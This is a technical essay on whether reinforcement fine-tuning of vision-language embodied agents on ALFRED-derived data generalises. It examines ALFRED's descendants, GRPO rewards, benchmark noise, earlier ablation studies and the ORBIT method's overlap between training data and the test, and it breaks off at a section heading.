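# Does reinforcement fine-tuning on benchmark-derived instructions generalise? Evidence from ALFRED and related tests of embodied agents

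## ALFRED, its descendants and what counts as a new instruction

ALFRED is a collection of household tasks in simulated rooms. Each task comes with written instructions and a recording of how to carry it out. ALFRED appeared in 2019 and has since become a common source of training data and test tasks for embodied agents, which are programs that perceive and act in a real or simulated place. Many recent embodied agents are small vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and write text. Developers tend to train them in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model samples its own answers, and the training algorithm shifts it towards those that score higher. Scores on tests built from ALFRED tend to rise after such training. The question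 is whether the gains from RFT extend to new instructions.

The agent may have learned to follow instructions, in which case it should also do better on requests written outside the benchmark, or it may have learned the test's format. Every task reaches the model inside a prompt template, the fixed text around the instruction, which gives the agent's role, the rules, the list of actions, the history so far and the required form of the answer. Training and test prompts often share this template, along with the action names and the output format. The degree of sharing is the prompt coupling, and when it is high, a model can gain points by getting better at that one format.

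To tell these explanations apart, something has to change between training and test. If only the wording of the instructions changes, an agent that learned to follow instructions should keep most of its gain. So might an agent that learned only the format, because a pretrained model already understands a good deal of English and can use that knowledge once it can write a valid answer. Only an agent that memorised particular sentences and plans should fail. Putting a new template around the same tasks, or renaming the actions, is a much sharper test. The gain should shrink or disappear if the agent learned only the format, and mostly survive if it learned to follow instructions. A new simulator would be the hardest test if its designers also wrote a new template, but if they kept the old one, an agent that learned only the format should improve there too.

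### Seven kinds of task in 120 rooms

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) defines seven task types. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of how to assemble agents from parts, gives an example of each: Pick & Place (place a bat on the bed), Pick Two & Place (put two pillows on the sofa), Heat & Place (put a heated apple in the fridge), Cool & Place (cool bread and place it on the countertop), Clean & Place (clean a mug and place it on the coffee machine), Examine in Light (examine a pencil under a desk lamp), and Stack & Place (place a box containing keys on a chair).

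A task type becomes a specific task when an object, a destination and a room are chosen. ALFRED has 58 object classes, 26 receptacle classes and 120 rooms, with thirty each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Shridhar and colleagues used 2,685 combinations and had a software planner solve each one three times from different starting positions, producing 8,055 expert demonstrations of about 50 small steps each. The planner had access to the location of everything in the room, while an agent under test sees only what is in front of it.

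The ALFRED team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch a video of each demonstration and tell a "smart robot" how to do the same, by writing a one-sentence goal and a set of step-by-step directions. At least three workers described each demonstration, which makes 25,743 descriptions in all, though they cover few kinds of goal. Other workers then compared the three descriptions and voted out any that didn't match, but some mistakes remained. When Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, prepared ALFRED's training instructions for their own planner, they removed those that named the wrong objects, which left about 15,000 out of 20,000, according to the paper's supplement.

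The training set has 21,023 descriptions in 108 rooms. Shridhar and colleagues divided the validation and test sets into "seen" and "unseen" parts according to whether the rooms occur in training. The seen validation set has 820 descriptions in 88 of the training rooms, and the unseen one has 821 in four new rooms. The seen test set has 1,533 descriptions in 107 training rooms, and the unseen one has 1,529 in eight new rooms. Neither validation set repeats a demonstration or a sentence from training.

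### ALFWorld, LoTa-ALFRED and EB-ALFRED

ALFRED's original agents chose among 13 low-level actions, such as moving ahead or rotating, and had to mark an object's pixels to interact with it. Language models plan more naturally in higher-level steps like "pick up the apple", and three later benchmarks adapt ALFRED to use such steps as actions.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned part of ALFRED into a text game with a matching 3D version. It kept six task types, dropping Stack & Place and everything that involves slicing, and replaced the human-written instructions with templates, two per task type. A heating task reads either "put a hot {obj} in {recep}" or "heat some {obj} and put it in {recep}", with the names filled in. These twelve templates cover all 3,553 training tasks.

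They also tested their agent, BUTLER, on goals written by people, after training it on an expert's moves for the templated goals. Its success in the 3D simulator was 19% in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones with templated goals, but 8% and 3% with human-written goals. The human-written goals contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occurred in the training goals, and BUTLER was a small network that got its knowledge of English from frozen word embeddings. I would expect a smaller drop from a current vision-language model.

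Still, only the wording of the instructions had changed, not the tasks. In a related failure, an earlier version of the agent, which picked each command from a list the game supplied, quickly overfitted and scored zero when moved to the 3D simulator.

In *LoTa-Bench*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) went back to the human-written instructions. Their ALFRED half, LoTa-ALFRED, gives a language model a short description of its role, six worked examples from the training set and the instruction. The model then chooses among 214 skills such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge". They left out Pick Two & Place, because their planner could not tell two objects of the same class apart, and ran most comparisons on 208 tasks from the seen-room validation set. The software let the model produce only text that matched a listed skill, so it could not answer in the wrong format.

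That changed with EB-ALFRED, the household test in EmbodiedBench. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*EMBODIEDBENCH*, 2025) built it on the LoTa-ALFRED simulator. They repaired some faults, restored the missing task type and corrected instructions, some of which said "potato" where the task needed a tomato. The model now gets an image and a numbered list of 171 to 298 actions, depending on the room. It must write a JSON object (structured text with named fields) containing a description of the scene, its reasoning, a plan and the number of each action. An attempt ends after 30 steps or once the model produces more than ten invalid actions. The success rate is the share of tasks in which every goal condition is met at the end.

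Small models have trouble with this format. Yang and colleagues counted 8.04 format errors per attempt for InternVL2.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, against 0.0067 for GPT-4o. InternVL2.5-8B met 2% of the subgoals. Training that only taught valid JSON could plausibly help such a model a lot. But small models have other weaknesses too. Qwen2-VL-7B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet made format errors at similar rates (1.69 and 1.54 per attempt), yet Qwen2-VL-7B met about 5% of subgoals while Claude-3.5-Sonnet met 65%.

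All 300 EB-ALFRED tasks come from ALFRED's validation tasks in seen rooms. They fall into six subsets of 50: Base, Common Sense, Complex Instruction, Visual Appearance, Spatial Awareness and Long Horizon. Base has plainly worded tasks that an expert can finish in fewer than 15 steps. Most of Common Sense and Complex Instruction consists of Base tasks that GPT-4o reworded. The lettuce task shows how:

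- Base: "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator."
- Common Sense: the lettuce becomes a "washed leafy green vegetable" and the refrigerator "a receptacle that can keep it fresh for several days".
- Complex Instruction: "For freshness, place the washed lettuce in the refrigerator", followed by a remark about "delightful recipe ideas".

The last version is longer, but it names both objects and is hardly more difficult. GPT-4o, with no training for this test, scored 64% on Base, 54% on Common Sense and 68% on Complex Instruction, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 72%, 66% and 76%. Doing as well on Complex Instruction as on Base is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model generalises, and Common Sense is a harder test.

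EmbodiedBench also contains EB-Habitat, which, like EB-ALFRED, has 300 tasks in six subsets but uses a different simulator with different rooms and objects. Its instructions come from Language Rearrangement, the instruction set of LLaRP, a project that used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a very large number of instructions. The agent has 70 actions and can navigate only to furniture and other receptacles, so it has to search for small objects that EB-ALFRED would let it "find" directly.

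### What each stage of training rewards

In SFT the training data consists of prompts with model answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of each token in the answer given everything before it. In symbols, it minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the given answer. Brackets, field names and action numbers count in this sum just as the choice of object does. The answers may be benchmark-derived data, built from the benchmark's own tasks, instructions or demonstrations. They may also be distilled data, which developers make by recording what a stronger model answers. Data can be both at once, for instance when a stronger model answers a benchmark's own prompts.

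Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on scores for its outputs, so it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. In online reinforcement learning, the model acts in the simulator and the outcome determines the score. With an offline reward, a program scores the model's plan by comparing it with a stored expert plan, without running the simulator. This takes little compute, but it can give a lower score to a good plan that differs from the stored one.

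A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage" relative to the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

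A made-up reward for the lettuce task gives 0.2 for valid JSON and up to 0.8 for the plan. Of four answers, the first is valid and correct and gets 1.0. The second is valid with half the plan right (0.6), and the third is valid with a useless plan (0.2). The fourth has a perfect plan but a missing bracket, so the scoring program cannot read it and gives 0. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.384, so the advantages are +1.43, +0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. The fourth answer gets the strongest push downwards despite its perfect plan, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within the group and cannot separate planning from formatting. Once all four answers are valid JSON, only the plans affect those differences. If all four get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

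Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages for prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single success has an advantage of 1.73 among four answers and 7.9 among 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. Some developers, including Xu and colleagues, leave the division out for this reason or others.

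There is some evidence from mathematics that narrow RFT can raise scores on test sets it did not target. The reinforcement stage in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English-language test sets, GSM8K and MATH. Scores rose on those (from 82.9% to 88.2% and from 46.8% to 51.7%) and on two Chinese test sets (from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%). However, SFT had already included Chinese problems, so the result does not show that the gains extend to languages or answer styles that were absent from the model's earlier training.

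### A ladder of novelty

"New instruction" can mean several things, and it helps to set them out in order.

| What is new at test time | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | "leafy green vegetable" for "lettuce" | Common Sense subset of EB-ALFRED |
| Object and place, in a known task type | trained on a heated apple for the fridge, tested on a heated potato for the counter | part of ALFWorld's unseen set |
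| Task type | trained without Stack & Place, tested on it | training on ALFWorld's tasks, testing on EB-ALFRED |
| Prompt template | tags around the answer where training had JSON | moving between ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED prompts |
| Action names | "grasp" for "pick up" | renamed actions; also ALFWorld against EB-ALFRED |
| Simulator | other rooms, objects and rules of movement | EB-Habitat |

The order is only rough, because a new template that a person would barely notice may be the biggest change in the table for a model with high prompt coupling. Prompts for related tasks can differ widely. The ALFWorld template in *HiPER* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, lists the currently possible actions and requires reasoning between one pair of tags and a single action between another. EB-ALFRED's template lists every action in the room by number and requires a JSON plan of up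 to 20 steps. The actions also differ. "Heat" is one command in ALFWorld, whereas an EB-ALFRED agent has to put the object in the microwave and turn the microwave on. Xu and colleagues swapped action names during training, such as "grasp" for "pick up", to keep their model from depending on ALFRED's small vocabulary.

For a model trained on ALFRED's training portion, EB-ALFRED probably tests only limited generalisation. The rooms and the seven task types are familiar. The instructions are worded differently, but the combinations of object and place may well be familiar too. ALFWorld describes its seen set, which comes from the same validation tasks, as known combinations of task type, object, receptacle and room with the objects moved around. A high score on EB-ALFRED is therefore mostly evidence that a model can handle new wordings and new starting positions. New rooms might not have added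 much difficulty in any case, since GPT-4o scored 56.3% on EB-ALFRED with images and 58.0% without them.

EB-Habitat differs from EB-ALFRED in its simulator, objects, instructions and several action names, but its prompt template is nearly the same. Both prompts open with the same sentences about a robot in a home, followed by rules for when each action is valid, a numbered action list, worked examples and six guidelines under nearly identical headings. Both also require the same kind of JSON. A model that learned to fill in this form from EB-ALFRED prompts should do better on EB-Habitat even if its planning has not improved, so a gain there cannot by itself settle whether the fine-tuning generalises.

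A reader can't tell from labels such as "unseen" or "out-of-distribution" which of these changes took place. In ALFRED, "unseen" means new rooms, but in ALFWorld it means new rooms and new task instances together, which Shridhar and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalisation. Xu and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" only for EB-Habitat, a new simulator. *RoboGPT-R1* (2025), which also trains a planner for EB-ALFRED, calls EB-Habitat "out-of-domain", data distilled from EmbodiedBench "in-domain" and other ALFRED-derived data "near-domain".

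### How large a difference has to be

With 50 tasks in a subset, one task is worth 2 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the testers could equally well have used. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 60% success rate on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 46% to 74%. On all 300 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points.

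Most claims about training concern a difference between two scores, and for that the errors combine:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

When two models score near 60% on one subset, their scores must differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. On the full 300 tasks, a difference of about 8 points is enough. BUTLER's fall from 19% to 8% on 140 tasks is significant, but the 1.7-point difference between GPT-4o with and without images is far too small to be.

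These thresholds are stricter than necessary when both models attempt the same tasks, since the models tend to find the same ones hard. Miller's paired version subtracts 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × the correlation between their task-by-task results under the square root. With a correlation of 0.5, the thresholds drop to about 14 points for a subset and 5.5 for the whole test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found roughly this level of noise on most tests. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But someone who has only two published percentages cannot compute the correlation and has to use the larger threshold.

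Most of the Common Sense and Complex Instruction tasks in EB-ALFRED reuse Base tasks, so the 300 results are not independent. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such cases. For an overall score of 60%, the standard error is 2.8 points if the results are treated as independent. It rises to 4.0 points, as if the test had 150 tasks, in the extreme case where every Base task has two rewordings and a model always succeeds or fails on all three together. The true figure is probably between the two.

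None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs. Wang counts the random seed used in training as another source of noise, and a comparison of one SFT model with one RFT model includes only one training run of each. If a reinforcement stage raises the success rate on a subset from 50% to 58%, the model has solved four more tasks, and a second run with another seed might not solve the same four.

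## How earlier supervised agents on ALFRED used the instructions

The worry that agents fit ALFRED's patterns instead of following its instructions predates reinforcement fine-tuning. Between 2019 and 2022, most ALFRED agents learned by imitation. A network learned to predict the expert's next low-level action from the goal, the step-by-step directions and the camera images. It could do this by using the text or by learning what usually happens in ALFRED's kitchens, where the expert often goes to the microwave after picking up a potato.

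Shridhar and colleagues tested how much the instructions helped ALFRED's first baseline, a recurrent network called Seq2Seq, by training versions without parts of the text. In familiar rooms, Seq2Seq completed 3.7% of the validation tasks with the goal and the directions, 2.3% with the directions alone, 0.1% with the goal alone and none without text. In new rooms, every version scored zero. The directions clearly helped in familiar rooms, but even the best version completed only about 30 of the 820 tasks there, too few to show much about how it used language.

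### Attention to the current direction

Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Are you doing what I say?*, examined the networks, without changing the text, to check whether agents focused on the direction they were carrying out. They could do this because ALFRED's data show which part of a demonstration belongs to each direction. At each step they found the word with the largest attention weight, which is a word's weight in the network's computation of the next action. Their "boundary adherence score" is the share of steps at which that word is in the direction being carried out. They also computed a version from gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the training loss for the predicted action.

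Seq2Seq scored 0.59 in familiar rooms, where evenly spread attention would score 0.29. In new rooms it scored 0.35, close to the 0.33 that evenly spread attention would score. MOCA, a stronger agent with separate branches for choosing actions and locating objects, scored 0.45 in familiar rooms and 0.44 in new ones. Although MOCA's attention score in familiar rooms was lower than Seq2Seq's, it completed 19.2% of tasks there, while Seq2Seq completed 3.7%.

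Chiang and colleagues then gave MOCA a "program counter", a number that points to the current direction and gives less weight to the others. With an extra training loss to keep the pointer in place, the attention score in familiar rooms rose to 0.78, but success rose only to 19.5%, a difference of two or three tasks. When they supplied the correct pointer position at every step, the attention score reached 0.99 but success fell to 6.2%. They still conclude that better alignment between text and action improves performance. Their results give this little support, and attention only indirectly measures whether behaviour depends on the text.

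### Deleting text and adding a step

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *ALFRED-L* by changing the text. They first deleted directional and spatial phrases such as "to the left", which by their count make up 81% of the tokens in ALFRED's instructions, from the input of trained agents. The agents then succeeded on 20% to 43% fewer tasks, except for Seq2Seq, which had almost never succeeded even with the full instructions. This loss is real but small given how much text was removed.

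In a second experiment, Akula and colleagues removed all the directions and retrained the agents on the goal alone. Successes fell by less than 7%, whereas removing the images reduced them to zero. They conclude that the agents made poor use of language and relied on visual regularities.

The second experiment conflicts with other measurements. Akula and colleagues report a relative loss of 1.5% for Seq2Seq in familiar rooms, where the original ablation found a nearly total loss. For HiTUT, an agent that predicts subgoals as well as actions, they report a loss of about 4%. But *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) lists HiTUT's test scores in familiar rooms as 21.3% with directions and 13.6% without, a relative loss of more than a third. Different task sets seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Success without directions also doesn't show that an agent ignores language, since the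 goal already states what the agent has to achieve. EB-ALFRED gives its agents no directions.

Their test of added steps is more convincing. They added steps to ALFRED's validation tasks. For example, after putting a spoon in a pan and going to the sink, the agent also had to go back to the stove. The wording was familiar, as "back" occurs about 9,800 times in ALFRED. The best agent in familiar rooms was a version of the Episodic Transformer, which Pashevich, Schmid and Sun introduced in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021). With one added step, its success rate in those rooms fell from 44.7% to 9.2%.

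A longer task offers more chances to fail, so some fall in success is inevitable. This agent completed 80% of individual walking steps in familiar rooms, so adding one more step should have left its success rate at roughly 36%. Akula and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to cases where the original end point was already close enough to the new one. When they removed the object-handling steps and kept only the walking, success rose to 51.3%.

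They attribute this to the agents overfitting to ALFRED's seven sequences of subgoals, one for each task type. Every training demonstration ends with the agent handling an object, so nothing in training taught it to walk somewhere afterwards. In new rooms, the same agent's success rate fell from 6.5% to 2.3%. The rough calculation predicts 3.3%, but with so few successes, the difference between 2.3% and 3.3% means little.

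### FILM's seven templates

FILM, Min and colleagues' agent, uses the seven task types explicitly. One copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, classifies the instruction by type. Four more copies then predict the object to move, its destination, whether to slice it, and any movable container that has to go with it, such as a cup with a knife in it.

In FILM, each task type has a handwritten plan with blanks to fill in. The plan for Clean & Place is to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, pick the object up again and put it at the destination. If the instruction calls for slicing, FILM adds steps to pick up a knife, cut the object and put the knife down. Min and colleagues wrote the plans in less than 20 minutes after looking at seven training episodes, and the plans cover all of the roughly 20,000 training episodes. The rest of FILM builds a map of the room,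 predicts where small objects might be, and follows fixed rules to walk there.

FILM's approach works on ALFRED because the test contains only the seven task types it covers. Once FILM has the right type and the right objects, its plan is correct. But it would fail on a hypothetical request to wash a potato, heat it and put it on the counter. Although FILM has every action this needs, its classifier must choose between Clean & Place and Heat & Place, so the potato would end up either cold or unwashed. To add an eighth type, someone would have to write another plan and retrain the classifier on labelled examples. TEACh, a dataset in the same simulator, has 12 task types, ranging from making coffee to preparing breakfast (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*).

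FILM completed 24.5% of test tasks in new rooms from the goal alone, against 16.3% for the best earlier agent. The handwritten plans explain little of this lead. Min and colleagues replaced them with BART, another pretrained language model, fine-tuned to write the sequence of subtasks itself, and success in the new validation rooms fell only from 20.1% to 18.0%. Perception mattered far more, since giving FILM perfect depth and object recognition raised success in those rooms to 55.1%. Adding a perfect reading of the instruction raised it to 62.5%.

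All the sequences in BART's training data followed the same seven patterns, so BART may just have learned the templates that Min and colleagues wrote by hand. Its result doesn't mean that a model free to write any plan would handle an eighth type of instruction. Min and colleagues called for a better method that isn't tied to particular types of instruction.

### Rewordings and synthetic instructions

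ALFRED has about three descriptions of each demonstration, so researchers can also change the wording while keeping the task fixed. Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions*, testing single steps instead of whole tasks. When picking up objects in new rooms, MOCA succeeded with at least one wording in 239 demonstrations, but failed with another wording in 84 of these (35%). Their own agent first reduces each direction to two labels, one of eight actions and one of 81 objects or places. It succeeded with at least one wording in 218 demonstrations and failed with another in 36 of these (17%). When they supplied the correct labels, it failed with another wording in 12 of 230 (5%). MOCA was therefore sensitive to how people phrased a direction, even though it kept about four-fifths of its successes when Akula and colleagues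 deleted the spatial phrases.

Pashevich and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity with synthetic instructions, strings such as "Goto Bed" or "Put Apple Table" taken from the planner that generated ALFRED's demonstrations. In pretraining, the language part of the network learned to translate human instructions into synthetic ones. In joint training, the agent also learned from 44,996 new demonstrations with synthetic instructions, all in the training rooms. The table gives success rates in percent.

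| Training | Validation, familiar rooms | Validation, new rooms | Test, familiar rooms | Test, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED's own data | 33.8 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 5.0 |
| with pretraining | 37.6 | 3.8 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| with joint training | 38.5 | 5.4 | not reported | not reported |
| with both | 46.6 | 7.3 | 38.4 | 8.6 |

The combined gain is well beyond chance, but joint training added demonstrations as well as a new kind of text. Pashevich and colleagues also tried labelling the extra demonstrations with machine-written English instead of the synthetic form, which helps to separate the two effects. That agent reached 37.4% in familiar rooms and 3.9% in new ones, so most of the gain in familiar rooms probably came from the extra demonstrations. The synthetic form did better in new rooms (5.4%), but the difference is about 12 tasks out of 821 and could be due to chance.

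When the jointly trained agent was tested on synthetic instructions instead of human ones, its success rate rose from 38.5% to 47.2% in familiar rooms, but only from 5.4% to 5.9% in new ones. Human wording therefore caused some of the agent's failures in familiar rooms, while most of its failures in new rooms had other causes.

The version of BUTLER that lost more than half its success on ALFWorld's human-written goals was trained on all six task types together. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each type. Averaged over the tasks, the separate agents' success fell from about 20% with templated goals to 12% with human-written ones in familiar rooms, and from 16% to 10% in new rooms. They kept around three-fifths of their success, compared with two-fifths or less for the joint agent. A likely reason is that an agent trained only on heating tasks doesn't have to work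 out from an unfamiliar verb like "warm" or "microwave" that the task involves heating. This suggests that some of the joint agent's loss came from failing to recognise the task type, though the evidence is tentative, with only 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones.

### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best validation score. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* how this misled them. They added three components to a baseline one at a time, and success in the new validation rooms rose from 4.7% to 9.3%, 11.8% and 13.8%. Their agent was then ahead of ABP, a leading agent at the time, which scored 12.55%. But in the test set's new rooms, their agent scored 8.6% and ABP scored 15.4%.

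The lead on validation was about ten tasks, and Kim and colleagues saw success rates vary by about 3 points between training runs with different random seeds, so they had no good evidence that their agent was better than ABP. The reversal on the test set, however, is much too large to come from the choice of tasks alone.

Kim and colleagues suspect that they had fitted their design to the unfamiliar rooms used for validation. This is plausible because there are only four, one of each kind. But their agent's score also dropped in familiar rooms, from 40.9% on validation to 35.4% on the test, while ABP's rose from 42.9% to 44.6%, so unfamiliar rooms can't be the whole explanation. Picking the best of many versions on the same tasks favours those that happen to suit these tasks, whether or not the rooms are familiar. Kim and colleagues propose avoiding this by ranking methods by the average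 of several trained variants.

The same problem can arise with EB-ALFRED, which reuses ALFRED's public validation tasks. A developer who uses the EB-ALFRED score to decide when to stop training and then reports that score has no separate test to reveal the mistake.

### Pretrained language models

ALFRED has only seven task types, so an agent can score well by recognising the type and finding the right objects. FILM is designed to do this, and the failures on added steps suggest that agents without handwritten plans had learned something similar. Good results in new rooms or with new wordings don't rule out this strategy, because the task types stay the same.

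It is less clear how far this applies to current vision-language models. The early agents gained little from general language pretraining. When Pashevich and colleagues gave the Episodic Transformer word representations from BERT, it scored 32.3% in familiar rooms, against 33.8% without them. But neither this agent nor BUTLER used a pretrained model to write the plan. In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (2020), language models did write the plans, turning *ALFRED* goals into sequences of commands without seeing the room. The plans could name a "lamp" when the room had a "desk lamp", but the results were good enough to suggest using language models as planners for such agents.

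A model that writes its plan as text isn't limited to a fixed list of task types, and after pretraining it can probably plan to wash a potato and then heat it. Fine-tuning on ALFRED's seven task types might preserve that ability or restrict the model to those types, and an ordinary ALFRED score would be much the same either way.

Pretraining also removed an obstacle to reinforcement learning. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train BUTLER by rewarding it for completed goals, but it almost never got a reward to learn from because it had to write each command token by token. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A pretrained model can often write a valid command from the start, or after a little SFT. One could test what reinforcement learning then adds by appending a step to EB-ALFRED's instructions, as Akula and colleagues did with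 ALFRED's, and comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning.

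## ORBIT: supervised training in the test's prompt, reinforcement in another

In *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with SFT and then RFT, and tested it on EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat after each stage. They have since revised the method twice, first in *Reinforced Reasoning for Interactive Multi-step Embodied Planning* and then in *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where they call it ORBIT.

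ORBIT's supervised stage uses the test's own prompt. Wu and colleagues deliberately changed the prompt and the action names for the reinforcement stage, and they argue that its gains therefore reflect generalisation. The success rate on EB-ALFRED rose from 57.3% after the supervised stage to 72.4% after the reinforcement stage.

### Two sets of training data

For the SFT data, Wu and colleagues had a stronger model attempt EB-ALFRED tasks and recorded its answers. They used Gemini-2.0-flash in their 2025 paper and don't name the model in their 2026 paper. For ORBIT they kept only attempts that completed the task. They split each attempt into one sample per step, for a total of 8,839, so that the model being fine-tuned learned to give the rest of the plan from any point.

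These samples come from the test itself. EB-ALFRED has only 300 tasks, so there are at least 29 samples per task on average. Wu and colleagues don't mention holding any tasks back, and they state that SFT used instructions from all the subsets. The 2025 paper gives "Rinse off a ladle and move it to the table" as an example of the SFT data and also as an EB-ALFRED task that GPT-4o-mini fails. So for at least some test tasks, the SFT data included the instruction, the prompt and an answer. A high EB-ALFRED score after such training is weak evidence of how well the model follows new instructions.

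Some tasks may have been held out of ORBIT's SFT data by accident, because the stronger model presumably failed them every time. Comparing success rates on tasks with and without SFT samples would show how much the overlap matters, but Wu and colleagues don't report these rates separately.

The RFT data come from ALFRED's expert demonstrations, which Wu and colleagues split in the same way into 43,898 samples. Each sample contains an instruction, the actions so far, the current image and the expert's remaining actions. The table compares the two examples in the 2026 paper.

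| | SFT sample | RFT sample |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Rinse off a ladle and move it to the table" | "put a towel into a garbage can" |
| Origin | a stronger model's attempt at an EB-ALFRED task | an expert demonstration in ALFRED |
| Actions in the prompt | 208, such as "find a Ladle" | 225, such as "goto garbagecan" |
| Stored answer | a description of the scene, reasoning, a plan in words and seven actions (find the faucet, turn it on, turn it off, find the ladle, pick it up, find the dining table, put the ladle down) | four actions (Goto handtowelholder, Pickup handtowel, Goto garbagecan, Put handtowel) |
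| Use in training | the model learns to reproduce every token | a program compares the model's own plan with it |

The actions differ in scope as well as name. The RFT prompt offers cleaning, heating and cooling as single actions. In EB-ALFRED, the agent has to clean the ladle by putting it in the sink, turning the faucet on and off and picking the ladle up again. A model that only copied action sequences from the RFT data would fail EB-ALFRED's cleaning tasks, so any benefit from RFT on those tasks has to carry over to plans with different steps.

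In 2025, Wu and colleagues said they did not reuse the SFT data in the reinforcement stage because the stronger model's plans might be poor and the prompts in that data were tightly coupled to the test's. They expected varied prompts to encourage generalisation and make the effect of reinforcement easier to isolate. In 2026, they added that the RFT data contain only Base-type tasks, so gains on the other subsets must reflect generalisation from RFT, not exposure to those subsets' kind of wording.

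However, the RFT prompt is more like EB-ALFRED's than this suggests. It opens with the same sentences about a robot in a home, and its six guidelines match almost word for word, including the limit of 20 actions per plan. Wu and colleagues changed the action names and some of the surrounding text, which lowers the prompt coupling on the input side, but they kept EmbodiedBench's output format, with the same fields.

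The 2025 example of an SFT answer is JSON, as the test's prompt requires, but the 2026 example puts the reasoning and the actions between special markers. If the 2026 example is typical, ORBIT's reinforcement stage also had to change the model's answer format. The evaluation software must have accepted the SFT model's answers, since that model scored 57.3%, so it is unclear whether the change in format affected the gain.

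### The prefix reward

With ORBIT's offline reward, an update takes about 2 minutes by Wu and colleagues' measurements, against 12 to 15 minutes for online reinforcement learning. The scoring program goes through the model's plan action by action and stops at the first difference from the expert's. If the expert's plan has k actions and the first n match, the accuracy reward is

R = n(n + 1) / (k(k + 1))

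This formula follows from giving the first action a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. The weights of the first n actions add up to n(n + 1)/2 and those of the whole plan to k(k + 1)/2. The reward is the first sum divided by the second.

For the four-step towel plan, k(k + 1) is 20. One matching action earns 2/20 = 0.1, two earn 6/20 = 0.3, three earn 12/20 = 0.6, and all four earn 1. The fourth match adds 0.4, so the reward favours plans that follow the expert to the end.

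It also treats the expert's plan as the only correct one. Suppose the model sends the robot to the garbage can first, then to the towel holder, and back to the can with the towel. The task would succeed in the simulator, but the first action differs from the expert's, so n = 0 and the accuracy reward is 0. The model would also earn 0 if it fetched a second towel from the counter instead. A plan that goes to the towel holder and then does nothing useful earns 0.1. If this plan appears in the same group of answers as one of the successful plans, and the two are equally well formatted, GRPO gives the useless plan the higher advantage.

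Wu and colleagues tested how sensitive the training is to flawed expert plans by adding irrelevant actions and detours. With 10% of the demonstrations altered, success on EB-ALFRED fell from 72.4% to 69.6%, and with 20% altered it fell to 64.0%. Altering a fifth of the data did about as much harm as discarding four-fifths of it, since training on a random fifth of the unaltered data gave 65.2%. This is to be expected with exact matching, because an irrelevant action near the start of the stored plan leaves every sensible answer with almost no accuracy reward.

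Responses can also earn a format reward of up to 0.5. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues gave 0.125 if all required fields were present and up to 0.125 for steps with a valid number and name. The remaining 0.25 depended on how many steps paired a number with the right name from the prompt's action list. In 2026 they describe the same parts but give the most weight to the required fields.

In 2026 they also tried each reward separately. The format reward alone produced no meaningful gain, and the accuracy reward alone did worse than the two combined. This is evidence that RFT did more than teach the model to fill in the fields, although the accuracy reward also depends on format because the program must be able to read the plan.

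During RFT, the model writes eight answers per prompt. The training software discards the prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of them earn the full accuracy reward, which with eight answers means none or all of them. Partial credit therefore never helps with a prompt on which the model can't yet find the expert's whole plan. RFT mostly makes the model more reliable at plans it already finds some of the time. In 2025, success on EB-ALFRED was 35.6% with the filter and 25.0% without it.

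### The bound on the gap to online reward

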